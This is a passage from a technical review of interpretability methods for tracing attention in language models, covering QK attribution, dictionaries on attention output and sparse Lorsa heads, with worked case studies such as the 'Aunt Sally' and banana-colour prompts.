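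### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output itself. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not how it found the name in the prompt.

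Researchers already had a likely explanation for that prompt. Small transformers contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The second failure was harder to explain by guessing. The prompt asked what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature for text that follows "(B)" and a direct path from the letter itself, but the graph didn't show how the model had picked 1945. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that were active on correct answers and showed with interventions that these mattered, but they could only guess how the features influenced attention.

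A better transcoder wouldn't fix either graph. With no reconstruction error, the replacement and completeness scores would be perfect, but the "Sally" graph would still omit the reason for the attention pattern. Both scores are computed on a model in which that pattern is already fixed.

It is hard to know how often this omission matters. Ameisen and colleagues report that it made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts, and they concentrated on case studies where attention wasn't central. Their published examples therefore probably make transcoder graphs look more widely useful than they are.

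### Dictionaries on attention output

One remedy is to train an SAE on each layer's attention output and add its features to the graph, as Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in combination with transcoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Each of these features reads the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so the edge to it from an earlier feature on another token is the formula above for a path through one head, summed over those heads. Ge and colleagues point out that the whole graph is then strictly linear with respect to the OV circuits and MLPs, so finding a node's effect needs no linear approximation.

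A dictionary for attention outputs adds a labelled node for what attention brought to a token, which a transcoder graph shows only as an edge. The attention weights are still treated as constants, so the "Sally" graph would gain a node for the copied name but still not show why the head attended to it.

The extra dictionaries also add an error node for every layer and token. Each error can look harmless alone, as the attention errors did in Pythia-70M. But errors from all the attention layers and MLPs add up in the residual stream. When Anthropic's researchers tried combining the two kinds of dictionary, error nodes dominated the attributions.

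### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

To explain the weights themselves, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) work with the scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They use SAEs on the residual stream, which write each token's stream as features plus a constant and an error. Substituting this for both $r_Q$ and $r_K$ gives

$$S_K = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{Q}\, z_j^{K}\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with a constant or an error}.$$

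Each term in the sum pairs one feature on the query token with one on the key token. A term can raise or lower the score, and the terms add up to the score exactly. This decomposition is called QK attribution. The two rows of contributions in the "Sally" and "Tom" table are such terms, and one of them involves the query's constant.

The number of pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features on each token, one head has 10,000 pairs for each combination of query and key. A 20-token prompt has 210 such combinations, because each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, which gives 2.1 million pairs per head.

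A shorter list gives each feature's marginal contribution, the sum of all the pairs it belongs to, but it hides which features work together. On a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" on the query interacted with "token after 'Mary'" on the key, while "name of an aunt or uncle" interacted with the same feature on the other token. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. If the two main pairs contributed 3 each and the mixed pairs contributed nothing, every feature would have a marginal contribution of 3. The marginals would be the same if all four pairs contributed 1.5 each, although the head would be combining the features differently.

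A token's attention weight also depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores. In the earlier table, the constant part of the query adds 1 to the scores of both "Sally" and "Tom", so it doesn't favour "Sally". A researcher has to compare the attributions for several tokens, and Kamath and colleagues still look for important cases of this by hand. They also leave the effect of word order for later work, though it would matter if a text mentioned two aunts.

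### Which heads carried an edge?

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so the researcher first has to find the heads that matter for an edge. This is difficult in graphs built from transcoders or a CLT because an edge can cross many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head at each layer or stay in the residual stream. That gives 13 choices per layer and 13⁵ (about 371,000) routes across five layers, not counting the different token positions each route could pass through.

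Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to cut these routes into single steps. One is a multi-token transcoder, which replaces an attention layer with features carried by combinations of heads. Another is to add SAEs on attention output. They chose the third, SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because the other two let errors accumulate. An edge then runs only from one layer to the next and has three parts, which pass through attention, through the MLP and straight along the stream. The attention part is

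$$\sum_h z_s z_t\,\big(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{(h)} d_s\big)\,\alpha_h,$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source token. Each term is one head's loading. Suppose the source's activation is 2 and the target's is 3. A head with an OV factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. If a second head has an OV factor of 1 and an attention weight of 0.1, its loading is 0.6, so the first head carries 80% of the attention part. Unlike transcoder edges, this formula uses the direction the target writes. Kamath and colleagues treat an SAE's encoder only as a tool for inferring activations, since the SAE doesn't stand in for any part of the model.

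This choice loses the main advantage of transcoders, because the MLP part of an edge passes through the original neurons again and so depends on the prompt. Paths also become longer, with one edge per layer, so errors have more chances to compound.

Residual-stream SAEs already captured what attention contributes before anyone computed QK attributions. Once a head has copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally", the residual stream at "Sally" contains "name of an aunt", and the SAE can have a feature for it. But that feature's activation doesn't show which head copied the information or why the head attended to "Aunt".

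An ordinary gradient through attention has a related limitation. If the researcher doesn't freeze attention in the earlier example, the gradient gives the "name of an aunt" feature 0.84 units of credit for the output, which includes its influence on attention. But removing the feature lowers the output by 1.52 units, much more than the gradient estimate, and the edge doesn't show whether the feature directed the head's attention or supplied content that the head copied.

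### What did QK attribution recover?

Kamath and colleagues returned to the prompts on which transcoder graphs had failed. For "Aunt Sally" they found two steps:

1. On the first "Sally", features for first names on the query interact with features on "Aunt" for titles that precede names. The heads involved copy information from "Aunt", so "Sally" is now marked as an aunt's name.
2. On the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They copy "Sally" to the output.

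To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the first "Sally", but only where the important heads' QK circuits read them. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence for the step because the intervention left the name itself available to copy. The intervention required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

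In the multiple-choice question, the important heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features on any prompt, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed those features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the effect on the model's answer supports this account. But they couldn't fully explain how the model identifies the correct answer. The inputs seemed to include features for the end of World War II, on 1945 and in the question, but error nodes hid the connections between tokens.

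QK attribution also helped explain how the model handled a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). A transcoder graph showed features for "small" activating features for "large", but not how the reversal happened. The edges passed through a limited set of attention heads, whose scores depended partly on "opposite" features on the query. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted French words similar to "petit" instead.

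The most informative case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is a given color. Features on "banana" activate a feature for plausible properties when the color is "yellow", and one for discordant statements when it is "red". This difference comes from which attention heads carry the edge, because the features on "banana" are too similar in the two cases to explain it. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, "yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. The signs are reversed in discordance heads.

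Edges with frozen attention can't represent a comparison between two tokens because they only add up contributions from separate tokens. For the same reason, no feature could detect "the sum is 5" directly from two numbers. QK attribution can represent the comparison because it multiplies a feature on one token by a feature on the other.

When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". On that prompt, a feature for numbers separated by 5 interacted with the second number, and there was no clear sign that the model worked out the sum and then compared it with 23. These are preliminary results from a few prompts and one model, but they are evidence of a way of checking an answer that researchers wouldn't have inferred from an MLP dictionary.

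### Replacing heads with sparse ones

All these explanations use the model's own attention heads, which are awkward units. The write-up of HeadVis, a visualisation tool on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, points out that a head combines two circuits, works across the whole context and can move many kinds of information. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, so QK attribution for one head could show only part of the mechanism. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update on Anthropic's work by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, mentions a toy model with this property.

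He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a sparse replacement in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active on each token. Like a transcoder, it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, except that the input comes from every token up to the current one. Each Lorsa head reads along a single direction $v_h$ and writes along a single direction $o_h$, so its activation is one number:

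$$z_h = \sum_K \alpha^{h}_K\,(v_h \cdot r_K).$$

If a head gives weight 0.9 to a token where it reads 2 and 0.1 to one where it reads 0, its activation is 1.8 and it adds $1.8\,o_h$ to the stream. An earlier feature $s$ on token $K$ contributes $z_s\,\alpha^{h}_K\,(v_h\cdot d_s)$ to that activation, and the head contributes $z_h\,(o_h\cdot u_t)$ to a later transcoder feature. Each head is now a node, so attribution no longer needs to separate routes through several layers of attention.

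He and colleagues found cleaner and more specific versions of known head types, such as induction heads. They also trained Lorsa and transcoders together on a two-layer transformer. They recovered an induction circuit from the combination, but the model was too weak for them to find more interesting behaviours involving transcoder features.

OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, calls such a combination a complete replacement model. It introduced the idea in February 2026, according to the page for its software library, *Llamascopium*. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable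 Attention* labels the set for the first layer "16k-k64", which suggests about 16,000 heads with 64 active on each token. This makes QK information available for an open model. No one had managed that with Anthropic's method when Lindsey and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025.

Replacing the attention layers with Lorsa adds a second approximation. Kamath and colleagues' feature pairs, together with the constant and error terms, add up to the attention score of a head in the original model. A Lorsa head computes its own scores, so its pairs explain the replacement, and the original layer might produce the same output by attending for different reasons. Researchers therefore need to check Lorsa's attention with interventions on the original model, as they do with transcoder edges. Errors could also accumulate, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, because a complete replacement model approximates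 both the attention layers and the MLPs.

### Other ways to simplify attention

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes most attention weights exactly zero. With CLTs for the MLPs, 16.1 times fewer query–key token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of the attribution between features than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. This leaves far fewer attention patterns to explain, but the graph describes the retrained model, which may not solve a task in the same way as the original.

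Researchers can also explain attention without a dictionary. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which looks in a single forward pass for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the query-key interaction space into a few interpretable parts. Neither method depends on an SAE's features, so both could help check whether a feature pair found by QK attribution reflects what the head computes or the choice of dictionary.
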